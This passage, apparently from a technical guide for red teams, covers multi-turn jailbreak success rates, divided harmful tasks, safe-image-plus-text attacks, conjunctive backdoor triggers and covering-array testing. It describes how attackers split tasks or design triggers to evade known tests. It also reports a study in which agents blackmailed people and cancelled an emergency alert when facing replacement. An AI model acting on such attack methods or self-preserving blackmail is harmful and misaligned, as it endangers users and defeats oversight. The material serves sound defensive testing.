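Most evaluations compare the attack success rate for single messages with the rate for whole conversations, rather than testing the parts of a conversation separately. The differences can be very large. In *Proprietary Problems* by Conley and Chang (2026), Cisco tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The last column of the table, calculated from Cisco's rates, shows how many independent single-turn tries would produce the multi-turn rate if every request had the same chance of success.

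| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Equivalent number of tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | about 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | about 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | about 7 |

Five to ten tries would be enough to explain gaps between single-turn and multi-turn rates that look like a collapse of the models' defenses. The true number is probably higher because real requests differ in difficulty. The calculation doesn't prove that extra tries caused the gaps, but Cisco's comparison can't rule that out, because its multi-turn attackers could adapt from one turn to the next while each single prompt was one attempt. The multi-turn rate was lower than the single-turn rate for all three of Amazon's Nova models, in one case by 35 points.

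Cisco's earlier study of eight open models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* by Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), leaves the same question unanswered. Its multi-turn attacks succeeded 26% to 93% of the time, two to ten times as often as its single-turn attacks, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*.

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared single prompts with conversations that had the same harmful aims, allowing one attempt at each. Longer conversations had a larger advantage. In the five harm categories where single prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised success by up to 44.8 percentage points. This is better evidence, but the comparison still favors conversations because the single prompts came from a different generator and the team selected its conversations partly for succeeding against test models.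 Picking the categories with the lowest single-turn rates also exaggerates the difference.

In the same study, trying each conversation ten times instead of once raised the success rate by 13 to 51 points, depending on the target model and the automated judge. The judges were not always reliable, and one agreed with human raters on only 13% of a DeepSeek model's answers.

Zhang and colleagues measured both effects for five published multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests. They first gave each attack its original settings, with up to 50 exchanges with the target. Then they allowed at most 10 exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. Finally they counted a success under those limits only if three different judges agreed. These are the results for GPT-5:

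| Attack method | Up to 50 exchanges | Up to 10 exchanges | Up to 10, all judges agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |

The attack's success rate falls from 81% to 11% on the same model. Crescendo's success hardly depends on the number of exchanges, so extra attempts do not explain it well. However, ten exchanges still allow more attempts than one, and the comparison does not show how well ten separate single prompts would have worked.

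Some evaluations find little or no gap between single-turn and multi-turn refusal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often eight models refused harmful agent tasks in each setting. The two rates differed by 6 points on average. Four models refused more often over many turns, and four refused less often. The two evaluations were built separately, and the researchers do not present them as a controlled comparison.

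*MHSafeEval* (2026), at the other extreme, tests models in the role of a counselor. Its full system produced harmful behavior in 92% to 98% of cases on GPT-3.5, Llama-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. Without multi-turn interaction, the rates were 50%, 15% and 16%. However, harm in counseling can come from the conversation as a whole, such as failing to challenge a client over many turns, and a single reply is less likely to show this kind of harm.

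Follow-up questions also add more risk than repeating the first question would. *TAF-MED* (2026) simulated 4,000 conversations with people who said they meant to treat themselves. Unsafe guidance appeared in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies, and 71.6% of the conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. Three independent tries at the first question would produce an unsafe reply in at most 60% of conversations, and in fewer if some questions are riskier than others. But the later messages asked different things, so the extra risk may come from those messages rather than from the conversation history. When the first reply was safe, the second was unsafe in 21.5% to 79.9% of conversations, depending on the kind of follow-up.

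Refusals hold up much better in some models than in others. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often an agent that had refused a dangerous request later completed it unsafely under continued pressure. The rate was at most 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 60% for Mistral Large 3.

### Taking turns out of the conversation

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) removed messages from the beginning of successful jailbreaks. They sent the remaining messages in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies, and looked for the shortest ending that worked as well as the full jailbreak. On average, about half of the messages were enough. For 111 successful five-turn attacks, the shortest sufficient ending averaged 2.6 messages.

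The two-turn attacks are the easiest to interpret. Depending on the attack method, 54% to 64% of them needed only the last message, so those were not conjunctive. The other 36% to 46% needed both messages. The first message was presumably not enough by itself, since the attacker went on to send a second, so these attacks fit an AND.

Those shares are rough because the procedure picks the shortest ending that worked in a replay, so a lucky run makes the earlier messages look unnecessary. Wei and colleagues also never removed a message from the middle, so an ending of three messages may contain one that does nothing. Extra history could also make an attack less likely to succeed. When the team resumed failed attacks from their most promising point, keeping only the needed messages worked better than keeping all of them on each of six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

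The experiment that comes closest to comparing matched attempts is in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Their multi-turn method obtained harmful answers from Llama-3-8B for 94% of requests. When they removed the history and sent repeated single-turn queries instead, the rate fell by 25.5 points, to about 68%. They conclude that isolated prompts cannot explain the failures, but most of the requests still got a harmful answer with no history. The single-turn queries kept the other parts of the method, including its framing, and those parts evidently accounted for much of the method's success.

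Li and colleagues also altered the history while keeping the final request fixed. Shuffling the earlier parts made the model comply less, though some of the drop could be because a shuffled conversation is less coherent. In Tong and colleagues' backdoors, by contrast, the order of the planted cues mattered little. Inserting a refusal into the history also lowered compliance, especially when the refusal came near the end. The model complied less when given the last two parts of the history than when given only the last part, which fits neither a strict AND nor a steady build-up.

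A harmless earlier turn has little effect by itself. *ALTSTEER* (2026) placed one innocent question on the same topic before each harmful request. An internal signal associated with refusal was active for 93.0% of the requests when they were sent alone and 89.5% when they followed the innocent question.

Wei and colleagues shortened only conversations that had already made progress as attacks. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, avoided this selection by replaying all 4,371 usable attacks from a public contest, whether or not they had worked. Contestants had tried to make an AI payment agent send money to a forbidden recipient. Uchibeke sent each attack to 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, once as the final message alone and once as the full sequence, and checked whether the money moved.

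For most kinds of attack, the earlier messages made no difference. In one family, however, the final message alone led to 1 forbidden payment in 2,184 replays, while the full sequence led to 112 in 2,183. Nearly all of the 112 came from related attempts that used a forged receipt. The number of replays was almost the same, so luck across repeated runs cannot explain the difference, although a longer sequence gives the agent more occasions to pay. Uchibeke did not delete the earlier messages one at a time, so the forged receipt may have worked only with all of them, or with just one. An average over all the attacks would have hidden this family's result or made it look like a general weakness to long conversations.

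### Harmful tasks divided into innocent requests

An attacker can also divide a harmful task so that the model never receives a request it would refuse. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of getting a remote job under a false identity. Requests for cover letters and answers to interview questions are common, so a model that receives them separately has no reason to refuse. The attacker in this benchmark can also use a weaker model alongside the well-guarded one.

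A multi-turn jailbreak eventually produces an unsafe reply, but a divided task may not, because the harm comes from combining the answers. A tester who grades those answers one by one will pass them all, and grading whole conversations may not help if the attacker spreads the requests over several accounts or days. To find out whether the task is conjunctive, the tester would have to withhold one answer and see whether the attacker can still finish. Often the attacker could get the missing piece from a search engine or from the weaker model, so many divided tasks are probably closer to "any *k* of *n*" than to a strict AND.

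*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats these tasks separately from direct harm, where a single message carries out the harmful aim. In its harder test set, every other request is harmless and unrelated to the task. The pieces can also go to different tools or outside agents, so that no single tool or agent receives the whole task. However, an agent working through a divided task typically does something harmful, such as obtaining login details, several requests before the last one, which gives a defender who follows the whole sequence a chance to step in early.

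### Safe text with a safe image

A photo of bleach next to an ammonia-based cleaner is harmless, and so is the question "Can I mix these to clean the bath?" Together they call for a warning, because the mixture gives off toxic gas. A model that just says yes fails because it ignores the combination, unlike a backdoored model, which fails by responding to it.

Hateful Memes, a dataset that Facebook released in 2020, is an early test of this kind. It includes memes whose picture and caption are harmless separately but hateful together. It also includes versions of these memes that are no longer hateful because the picture or caption has been replaced, so a classifier that relies on only the picture or only the caption does badly.

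For chat models, the SIUO benchmark (short for "safe inputs but unsafe output") pairs a safe text with a safe image whose combined meaning can lead to an unsafe answer. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists self-harm, illegal activity, privacy and discrimination among SIUO's subjects. The Multimodal Situational Safety benchmark pairs a question with two scenes, one where answering is fine and one where it is dangerous.

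Newer benchmarks try to ensure that neither the image nor the text reveals the danger by itself. *CSR-Bench* (2026) points out that in many older test items the text or the image was already unsafe, so a model could refuse correctly without combining them. Its own safety items pair a low-risk image with a low-risk text. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) applies a similar rule to the pairs that its AI agents generate. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) has separate categories for an unsafe image, an unsafe text, both, and a safe pair that is harmful only in combination. Only the last category is conjunctive, and an overall score would hide a model's results on it.

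The items in *UniSAFE* (2026) instead split a harmful instruction between the image and the text, so each pair is a small divided task. A model that reads both parts as one instruction could refuse it as it would any other harmful instruction. The cleaning products require more, because the model has to know what happens when they mix. A tester should treat the two kinds separately, since training that helps a model with split instructions may not help it recognize a dangerous situation.

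### A goal conflict and a threat of replacement

Cues can also be facts about an AI agent's situation. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, models from several developers managed email in a simulated company and sometimes resorted to blackmail, although nobody had told them to. The researchers varied whether the company planned to replace the model or restrict its ability to act, and whether the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction.

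Anthropic reports that either a threat or a goal conflict was enough to produce the harmful behavior, so it did not require both. The two together could still produce it more often than either alone.

In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die when they faced both a threat of replacement and a conflicting goal, according to Fortune (2025). Because the scenario always contained both cues, the results cannot show that both are necessary. Anthropic called the setup extremely contrived and the combination of events even less likely than the blackmail scenario. It has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

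The comparison may have left another cue in place. Wyatt Walls, whose test thezvi quotes in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, found signs that the self-preservation depended on one line of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) that hinted at the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. If so, the behavior requires that line and a threat, a goal conflict, or both. Checking this would require running all eight combinations of the three cues.

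## Testing combinations of cues systematically

A tester who suspects three cues can run all eight combinations, but ten cues have 1,024, and each may need several runs. Red teams, which attack a model to find its flaws before others do, can reduce the number of tests with *combinatorial testing*, a method from software engineering. They choose a small set of tests in which every pair or triple of cues appears together at least once. Ten thousand random requests would probably miss the payroll trigger, but twelve tests chosen to cover every triple of ten cues are certain to include it if payroll, PHP and December are among the ten.

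### Turning requests into factors

A *factor* is a property of the input that the tester varies, and its *values* are the settings it can take. A red team testing a coding assistant might start with these:

| Factor | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Topic | payroll, payments, web forms, games |
| Programming language | PHP, Python, Java |
| User's role | employee, administrator, outside contractor |
| Date | ordinary day, late December, several years ahead |
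| Tool access | none, database, email |
| Earlier turn | none, harmless question, request the model refused |

The six factors have 972 combinations. Each test takes one value from every row, and a person or another model then writes a natural request that fits those values. In one test, an administrator whose assistant can query a database might ask a harmless question and then, on December 20, request a payroll form in PHP.

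The choice of values limits what the tests can find. If the tests use only one date in March and one in July, combining those dates with other factors will not reveal a December trigger. Testers also have to divide quantities such as length into ranges, and a tester whose "long" inputs had 50 tokens would miss the backdoor with a 64-token limit described earlier.

The meaning of "all pairs" also depends on how the tester divides the input into factors. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images, using five kinds of image damage and five kinds of text error, each at four strengths. If the image version and the text version are two factors with 20 values each, covering every pair takes 400 tests. If kind and strength count separately, there are four factors and 25 tests are enough, but the tester could truthfully report covering 100% of pairs in either case.

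Some combinations are impossible, such as a first message that follows up on an earlier one. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with 36 configurations, two of which break a rule. Nine of the remaining 34 cover every valid pair of values. The tester has to exclude impossible combinations while building the set, because deleting a test afterwards also removes the valid pairs in it.

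### Six tests for every pair

The *t-way coverage* of a test set is the share of all value combinations of any *t* factors that appear in it. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, write it as

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|\mathcal{U}^t|},$$

where the numerator counts the valid *t*-way combinations in the test set *D* and the denominator counts all the valid ones. A *covering array* of strength *t* is a test set for which this share is 100%.

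Ten yes/no factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, for a total of 180 combinations. A single test covers 45 of them. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) reports that six tests are enough to cover all 180, and that no smaller set will do. In the array it describes, every factor is "no" in the first test. Each factor is then "yes" in a different set of three of the other five tests, and there are exactly ten such sets, one for each factor.

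| Factor | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payroll | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| PHP | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| December date | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Prompt not in English | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Administrator role | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Database access | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
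| Earlier turn about passwords | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Image attached | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Long prompt | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Retrieved document | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

This works because the cues in any two rows appear in different groups of three tests, chosen from the same five. Two such groups must share at least one test, which has both cues. Each group also includes a test that the other lacks, which gives the two cases with only one cue. The first test has neither cue.

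However, no test in the table has payroll, PHP and December together. Tests 2, 4, 5 and 6 each have only two of the three cues, so a model with the payroll backdoor would pass all six tests. Three yes/no factors have eight combinations, and six tests can cover at most six of them, or 75%. This array covers 660 of the 960 three-way combinations, or 69%. Five factors have 32 combinations, so six tests can cover at most 19% of them.

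Lawrence and colleagues' tables give 12 as the smallest number of tests that covers every triple, so at least one of those 12 must contain the payroll trigger. Most of the gain over random traffic, though, comes from deliberately using each cue in about half of the tests. If a coin flip decides whether each test includes each cue, 12 tests have an 80% chance of containing the payroll trigger, and 23 have a 95% chance. A red team without software for building covering arrays can therefore still get most of the gain by using coin flips.

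### How the number of tests grows

The strength of the array, the number of values and the number of factors affect the cost very differently. For ten yes/no factors, Lawrence and colleagues give these sizes:

| Strength *t* | Combinations to cover | Smallest number of tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 180 | 6 |
| 3 | 960 | 12 |
| 4 | 3,360 | 24 |
| 5 | 8,064 | 48 to 56 |
| 6 | 13,440 | 96 to 116 |

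The last two rows are ranges because mathematicians had not found the exact minimum when the survey came out. Each step up in strength roughly doubles the number of tests, since any *t* yes/no factors have 2^*t* combinations and the array needs at least one test for each.

Covering all *t*-way combinations of factors with *v* values each takes at least *v*^*t* tests, so the number of tests needed rises quickly as values are added. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists arrays that cover all four-way combinations of factors with six values each. For ten factors, the listed array has 3,713 tests, compared with 24 for yes/no factors. One program generated the table's arrays, and smaller ones may exist, but none could have fewer than 1,296 tests.

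Adding factors requires comparatively few extra tests. Going from 10 factors to 20 in the NIST table raises the number of tests by 62%, to 6,015. For yes/no factors, 12 tests cover every triple whether there are six factors or eleven. In general, for a fixed strength, the size of the smallest array grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of factors. A tester who thinks an odd detail might be a cue should usually add it to the list as a yes/no factor, and keep the longer lists of values for the few factors that need them.

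### Evidence from ordinary software

Software testers had been testing pairs of values for decades before NIST first measured how many faults need larger combinations, in a series of studies between 1999 and 2004. The studies found that one or two conditions were enough to cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. A typical two-factor fault in NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* appears only when an altitude is zero and a volume is below 2.2. NIST lists medical devices, a web browser, a server and a NASA database among the systems studied. The faults in these systems occurred naturally, but a further study, of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, used errors that researchers had inserted.

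In Qin and colleagues' summary of the results, testing all pairs can detect over 70% of faults, and testing all triples can detect about 90%. The share for pairs varies widely between studies, from 50% to 97% according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*. The largest number of interacting conditions in the data was six, according to slides by Kuhn (2012), one of the NIST researchers. Kuhn thought pairwise testing was not enough and called for more empirical work.

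Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) argue in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that if every fault takes at most *n* parameters to trigger, then testing all combinations of *n* parameters is effectively as good as exhaustive testing. They exclude software whose behavior depends on complex sequences of events. This exclusion applies to chat models, because a chat model's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation. Testers can add earlier turns as a parameter, but that covers only the few histories they thought to list.

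Kuhn's slides also suggest that testing and use may remove the simple faults first, so that the faults left in heavily used programs need more conditions to trigger them. If that applies to AI models, low-strength arrays would be least useful for the models that companies have already tested most.

A more basic problem is that the NIST figures describe mistakes. When programmers forget a case, it is usually a simple one, and they are not trying to avoid the tests. Someone who plants a backdoor chooses how many cues it requires, and the 70% and 90% figures give no information about that choice.

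### A precedent with a malicious designer

Chip makers have faced this problem for years. A *hardware Trojan* is a malicious change to a circuit that stays inactive until its trigger occurs. *MERO*, a paper on finding Trojans by testing, gives an example that activates only when one signal is 0 and two others are 1, so the trigger needs all three cues together. *TAAL* (2019) describes how an attacker could design such a trigger to get past the manufacturer's tests. The attacker chooses the number of trigger inputs, picks an activation pattern that does not appear in the production tests, and builds the Trojan around it.

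Encryption chips are particularly difficult to test because an attacker can use bits of the incoming data as the trigger. There are too many bits to test every input, and no bit is a more likely choice than another. Lesperance and colleagues (2015), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Exhaustive Testing k bit Subspaces*, start from the observation that an attacker can realistically use only a few bits. Their tests aim to cover every combination of values for any *k* bits, which guarantees detection of Trojans with fewer than *k* trigger bits.

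*Exciting FPGA cryptographic Trojans using combinatorial testing* (Kitsos, Simos and colleagues, 2015) was an early use of combinatorial testing against Trojans in reprogrammable chips. *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits* (Kampel, Kitsos and Simos, 2022) used the method to locate Trojans in encryption circuits. According to a poster on this work from SBA Research (2022), the tests can find the exact input pattern that triggers a Trojan, but only below a certain "undetectability level", beyond which engineers can turn to established hardware tests.

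The method carries over to AI models, but its guarantee is weaker. One reason is that it is unclear what would limit an attacker to a few cues, since the extra partial-trigger examples may not be much of a burden. Suppose a red team uses 24 tests to cover all four-way combinations of ten factors, each either present or absent. Those tests cover at most 24 of the 32 combinations of any five factors, and at most 24 of the 256 combinations (9%) of any eight. Covering every eight-way combination would take at least 256 tests, each of which may need repeats and someone to judge the replies.

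Second, nobody can list every property of a prompt the way an engineer can list a chip's input bits. If a red team leaves the date off its list and runs every test in June, it will miss a trigger that requires a December date, even if it tests all 1,024 combinations of ten other two-valued factors. Randomly varying unlisted properties between runs, such as the wording, names, supposed date and layout, gives testers some chance of hitting a cue they didn't list.

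Attackers may also know which tests a company uses, as they do in *TAAL*. Someone who had seen the six-test table could pick payroll, PHP and December because they never occur together in it. But a covering array is still a covering array after the tester shuffles the factors or swaps "yes" and "no" for any of them. A red team can make these changes secretly before each release, so an attacker cannot know which of the larger combinations the tests will omit.

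Red teams have an advantage over chip testers because attackers often fail to plant the condition they intended. When Huang and colleagues trained a two-cue backdoor without partial-trigger examples, it responded to one cue alone. The six-test array would easily catch this backdoor because each cue appears three times.

For complicated processors, engineers sometimes measure how many Trojans their tests detect rather than try to guarantee detection. *COVERT* (2026) put simulated Trojans with multi-event triggers into an open-source processor and counted how many its tests activated. The share ranged from about 60% in the part that fetches instructions to nearly 100% in the parts that decode them and do arithmetic. A red team could do the same by training harmless backdoors with two, three and four cues into copies of its model and checking how many the tests find. Colleagues who don't run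 the tests should choose the cues, because otherwise every cue will be on the testers' list of factors.

### Repeated runs

A covering array assumes that a fault appears whenever its conditions hold. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce safe code once and unsafe code the next time. Cody and colleagues note that testing a combination only once may therefore be inadequate. If the full trigger produces the behavior with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is

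$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

For a behavior that appears 30% of the time, eight runs give a 94% chance and nine give 96%.

| Share of runs with the behavior | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |

Running each of the 12 tests nine times takes 108 runs, which is still a small number. The same runs test smaller combinations more often. In an array that covers all triples of yes/no factors, every pair of values appears in at least two tests, because it must appear with each value of any third factor, so a two-cue trigger gets at least 18 runs. The tester can reword the request for each run, which also varies the unlisted details, although the rewording may change *p*.

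Results can still vary between runs when a model always picks the most likely next word. Wan and Wang used this setting, and when they reran the failures of two Qwen models on the original setup, about 90% recurred. Of the passing tests they reran for comparison, 0.3% to 0.6% failed.

The run counts also assume that the tester recognizes the behavior. If a reviewer or an automated judge catches only 80% of unsafe programs, a behavior that occurs in 30% of runs is detected in only 24%, and the tester needs 11 runs. A high background rate is a bigger obstacle. At DeepSeek-R1's rate of 19%, 108 runs would produce about 20 flawed programs without any trigger, so the red team would need far more than nine runs to compare rates with and without the suspected cues.

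### How a refusal hides other faults

Few tests are needed because each one checks many combinations at once, but one cue can therefore spoil a whole test. Suppose the earlier turn about passwords makes the assistant refuse the rest of the conversation. Tests 2, 4 and 6 in the table then produce no code. The six tests together cover every pair, but only tests 1, 3 and 5 show how the model writes code, and they contain 99 of the 144 value pairs of the other nine factors, or 69%. Payroll with December is among the missing pairs because it occurs only in test 4. Software testers call this *masking* because the first fault or error message prevents the program from reaching the second.

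The tester should calculate coverage only from tests that reached the behavior under study, then build new tests for the missing combinations without the cue that caused the refusal. Some tests should keep that cue, because a refusal can be part of the path to a trigger. In the robbery-and-drugs backdoor of Hao and colleagues, the model refused the first harmful question and answered the later one, so a red team that ended every conversation at the first refusal would have missed the backdoor.

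A refusal can also mask a fault within a single reply. If the model refuses to write a payroll form because another request in the prompt looks suspicious, the test can't reveal that the model would have left out input checks. Where possible, a test should contain at most one element that is likely to cause a refusal. This makes the array somewhat larger, and pairs of such elements need separate tests.

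### Coverage and failures in AI models

Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test suites for ordinary open-source programs and concluded that the share of value combinations a suite covered was a valid predictor of how well it found faults. Results for AI models are mixed and depend on what the factors are.

Cody and colleagues trained an image classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors, including the digit, the amount of ink and the image's region in a map learned by another neural network. Among images rotated by 45 degrees, the classifier's accuracy was 49% on those whose pairs of factor values had all occurred in the training data and 18% on the rest. But in initial experiments without the learned region, the training data's coverage of pairs was not correlated with error, because rotation hardly changed the other factors.

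Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, looked at six more datasets and found that the link varied a great deal between them. Letting an algorithm try to learn better factors helped in 10 of 18 comparisons but made results worse in all three comparisons on a rice dataset. They also report an earlier criticism that most of the combinations a coverage measure counts never occur naturally. This matters for predicting everyday errors, but it matters less when testing for planted triggers, since an attacker may prefer a combination that ordinary users rarely produce.

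Wan and Wang's study is the clearest evidence for testing combinations and against relying on pairwise arrays. They ran 1,500 questions through four models with 2.7 to 8 billion weights, using all 400 combinations of image damage and text error. In one example, a model correctly answered "Black" when the photo was slightly blurred or the question had a few misread characters, but answered "Brown" when both changes were present. Among the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly in all 40 tests with only one kind of change, 26% to 29% failed in at least one combination. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed, so an average score would have looked excellent.

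The researchers then compared ways of spending 25 combined tests per question. This is how many of the affected questions each method found:

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

Covering arrays found more failures than random choice but fewer than trying the strongest changes first. The failures were wrong answers, not unsafe behavior. Heavier damage causes more errors, and models tend to fail on similar combinations, so the other methods could use these patterns to find failures. A planted payroll trigger has no such pattern, because its cues can't be ranked by strength (PHP is not a stronger version of Java) and another company's model will not have the same backdoor. A red team should therefore use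 past failures to look for accidental weaknesses and reserve some of its tests for a covering array, which does not depend on the attacker repeating an old pattern.

Predicting the effects of larger combinations from tests of smaller ones can also miss a conjunctive trigger. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested a system with one or two changes to the input and trained a small model to predict its accuracy under three or four. The overall error was under 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the system. This works when the effects of the changes build up in a regular way. For example, if a system is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate changes, and the changes act independently, it should be right about 50% of the time under all three. But if a trigger needs three cues together, every test with one or two cues looks normal, so the method would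 predict normal behavior with all three.

In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure combinations of concepts that safety prompts activate inside a model. They ran 100 harmful prompts through each of three open chat models and extracted 64 main directions in which the models' internal activity varied, which they treat as safety concepts. One of their measures is the share of concept pairs that at least one test prompt activates together. Adding harmless prompts to one test set raised older measures, which count active neurons (the network's individual computing units), by 22% on average, but raised the concept measures by less than 1%. Adding successful jailbreaks clearly raised the concept measures.

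That property is useful for judging a collection of jailbreaks, but it is a drawback for finding conjunctive triggers. A request for payroll code in PHP on a December date looks harmless, so it would probably add little to the concept score, even though the red team needs exactly that test. The pair measure can also be close to its maximum already. On Qwen-2.5, the ordinary harmful prompts in one dataset activated virtually every pair, so better prompts could hardly raise it.

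With AI agents, there are combinations of actions to test as well as combinations of words. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a language model list possible sequences of tool calls and then write scenarios with different user roles, business settings and degrees of delegation. In one failure, the user asked an agent to answer an email about an invoice and use the payment link in that email. The agent answered the right email but took the link from a different, forwarded one.

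The team tested what three existing benchmarks had missed by turning the failures in those benchmarks into safety rules and giving the rules to the agents. Any new scenario that remained unsafe counted as uncovered. They conclude that the benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered, but the figure depends heavily on the agent. Across five environments, it was 7% to 13% for GPT-5 and 28% to 46% for the smaller Qwen3-32B. The measure evidently reflects both what the benchmarks left out and how well an agent applies the rules.

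The team found a larger share of cases as it generated more scenarios, until the share leveled off. Chen and colleagues do not claim completeness, since the space of unsafe interactions has no limit. The leveling off may also mean only that the model writing the scenarios had stopped producing new ones. Testing with a covering array has a definite end point, but only because the tester fixes the list of factors beforehand.

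### What to record and what to claim

A coverage figure means little without the list it refers to, so the red team should record every factor and value, the combinations it excluded and why, and the details it varied at random. It should also keep the exact prompts and replies, the model version, the standing instructions, the available tools and the settings that control random word choice. For each test, it should record the number of runs, refusals and unsafe results, along with the rate of unsafe results on ordinary requests. It should keep the passing tests as well, because anyone trying to isolate the cues behind a failure will need them.

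A red team with a large collection of old prompts can build on it. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* points out that any set of tests covers some share of the *t*-way combinations, even if it wasn't designed to. The team can label its old prompts by factor, calculate their coverage and write new prompts only for the missing combinations. It should report coverage of pairs, triples and four-way combinations separately, because a set of prompts that covers every pair can still miss many of the larger combinations.

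If all 108 runs of the 12-test array end without a refusal or an unsafe program, the red team can report that it tested every three-way combination of ten named cues nine times. If a trigger required up to three of those cues and produced recognizably unsafe code at least 30% of the time, the runs had at least a 96% chance of revealing it. The result does not rule out a backdoor, and the team cannot use it to estimate the probability of triggers that need more cues or a cue outside the list. The result also applies only to the system tested, so the team would need to run the array again after adding a tool, changing the system prompt or training the model further.

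## What single-feature attribution shows and what it misses

When a test turns up an unsafe program, the red team still has to find which parts of the request caused it. *Attribution* methods score how much each element of an input contributed to the output, and most score one element at a time. With a conjunctive trigger, the starting request matters more than the choice of method. Removing single elements from a request that contains the full trigger can expose every cue, while adding single elements to an ordinary request shows nothing.

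### Five scores for an AND

In the payroll example, let *f*(*S*) be 1 if the assistant leaves out the input checks when a request contains the set of cues *S*, and 0 if it writes a normal program. *f*(*S*) is 1 only when *S* contains all three cues.

*Leave-one-out* removes one cue from the full trigger. Removing the December date changes the output from 1 to 0, so December scores 1, as do payroll and PHP. *Add-one-in* inserts one cue into a request that has none. Adding payroll alone leaves the output at 0, so payroll scores 0, as do the other two.

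The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes it as a random process in which elements are added one by one in random order and the change each one makes is averaged. Three cues can be added in six orders. The behavior starts when the last cue is added, and each cue comes last in two of the six orders, so each Shapley value is 1/3. The *Banzhaf value* instead averages the change over every combination of the other cues. The December date has four such combinations, and adding it starts the behavior only when payroll and PHP are both present, so its value is 1/4.

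If a trigger needs *k* cues together, each cue has a Shapley value of 1/*k* and a Banzhaf value of 1/2^(*k*−1). Each cue of a ten-cue trigger would have a Banzhaf value of about 0.002, which a tester could easily mistake for noise.

A *gradient* measures how fast the output changes when an input changes very slightly. To calculate one here, cues must be able to be partly present, so let each *x* run from 0 to 1 and write the AND as a product:

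$$f = x_1 x_2 x_3, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = x_2 x_3.$$

The gradient for one cue is 1 when the other two are fully present and 0 when either is absent. Integrated Gradients, a popular method, averages the gradient along a straight line from no cues to all of them, which gives

$$\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \frac{1}{3},$$

the same as the Shapley value. Real models are less obliging. If the model switches abruptly from safe to unsafe code, its output may be almost flat on either side of the switch, and the gradient can then be close to 0 even on a request with the full trigger.

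### OR and XOR

The table gives the score of each cue for an AND and an OR of three cues and for an XOR of two.

| Score | AND of three | OR of three | XOR of two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out, all cues present | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Add-one-in, no cues present | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, all cues present | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Gradient, no cues present | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
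| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

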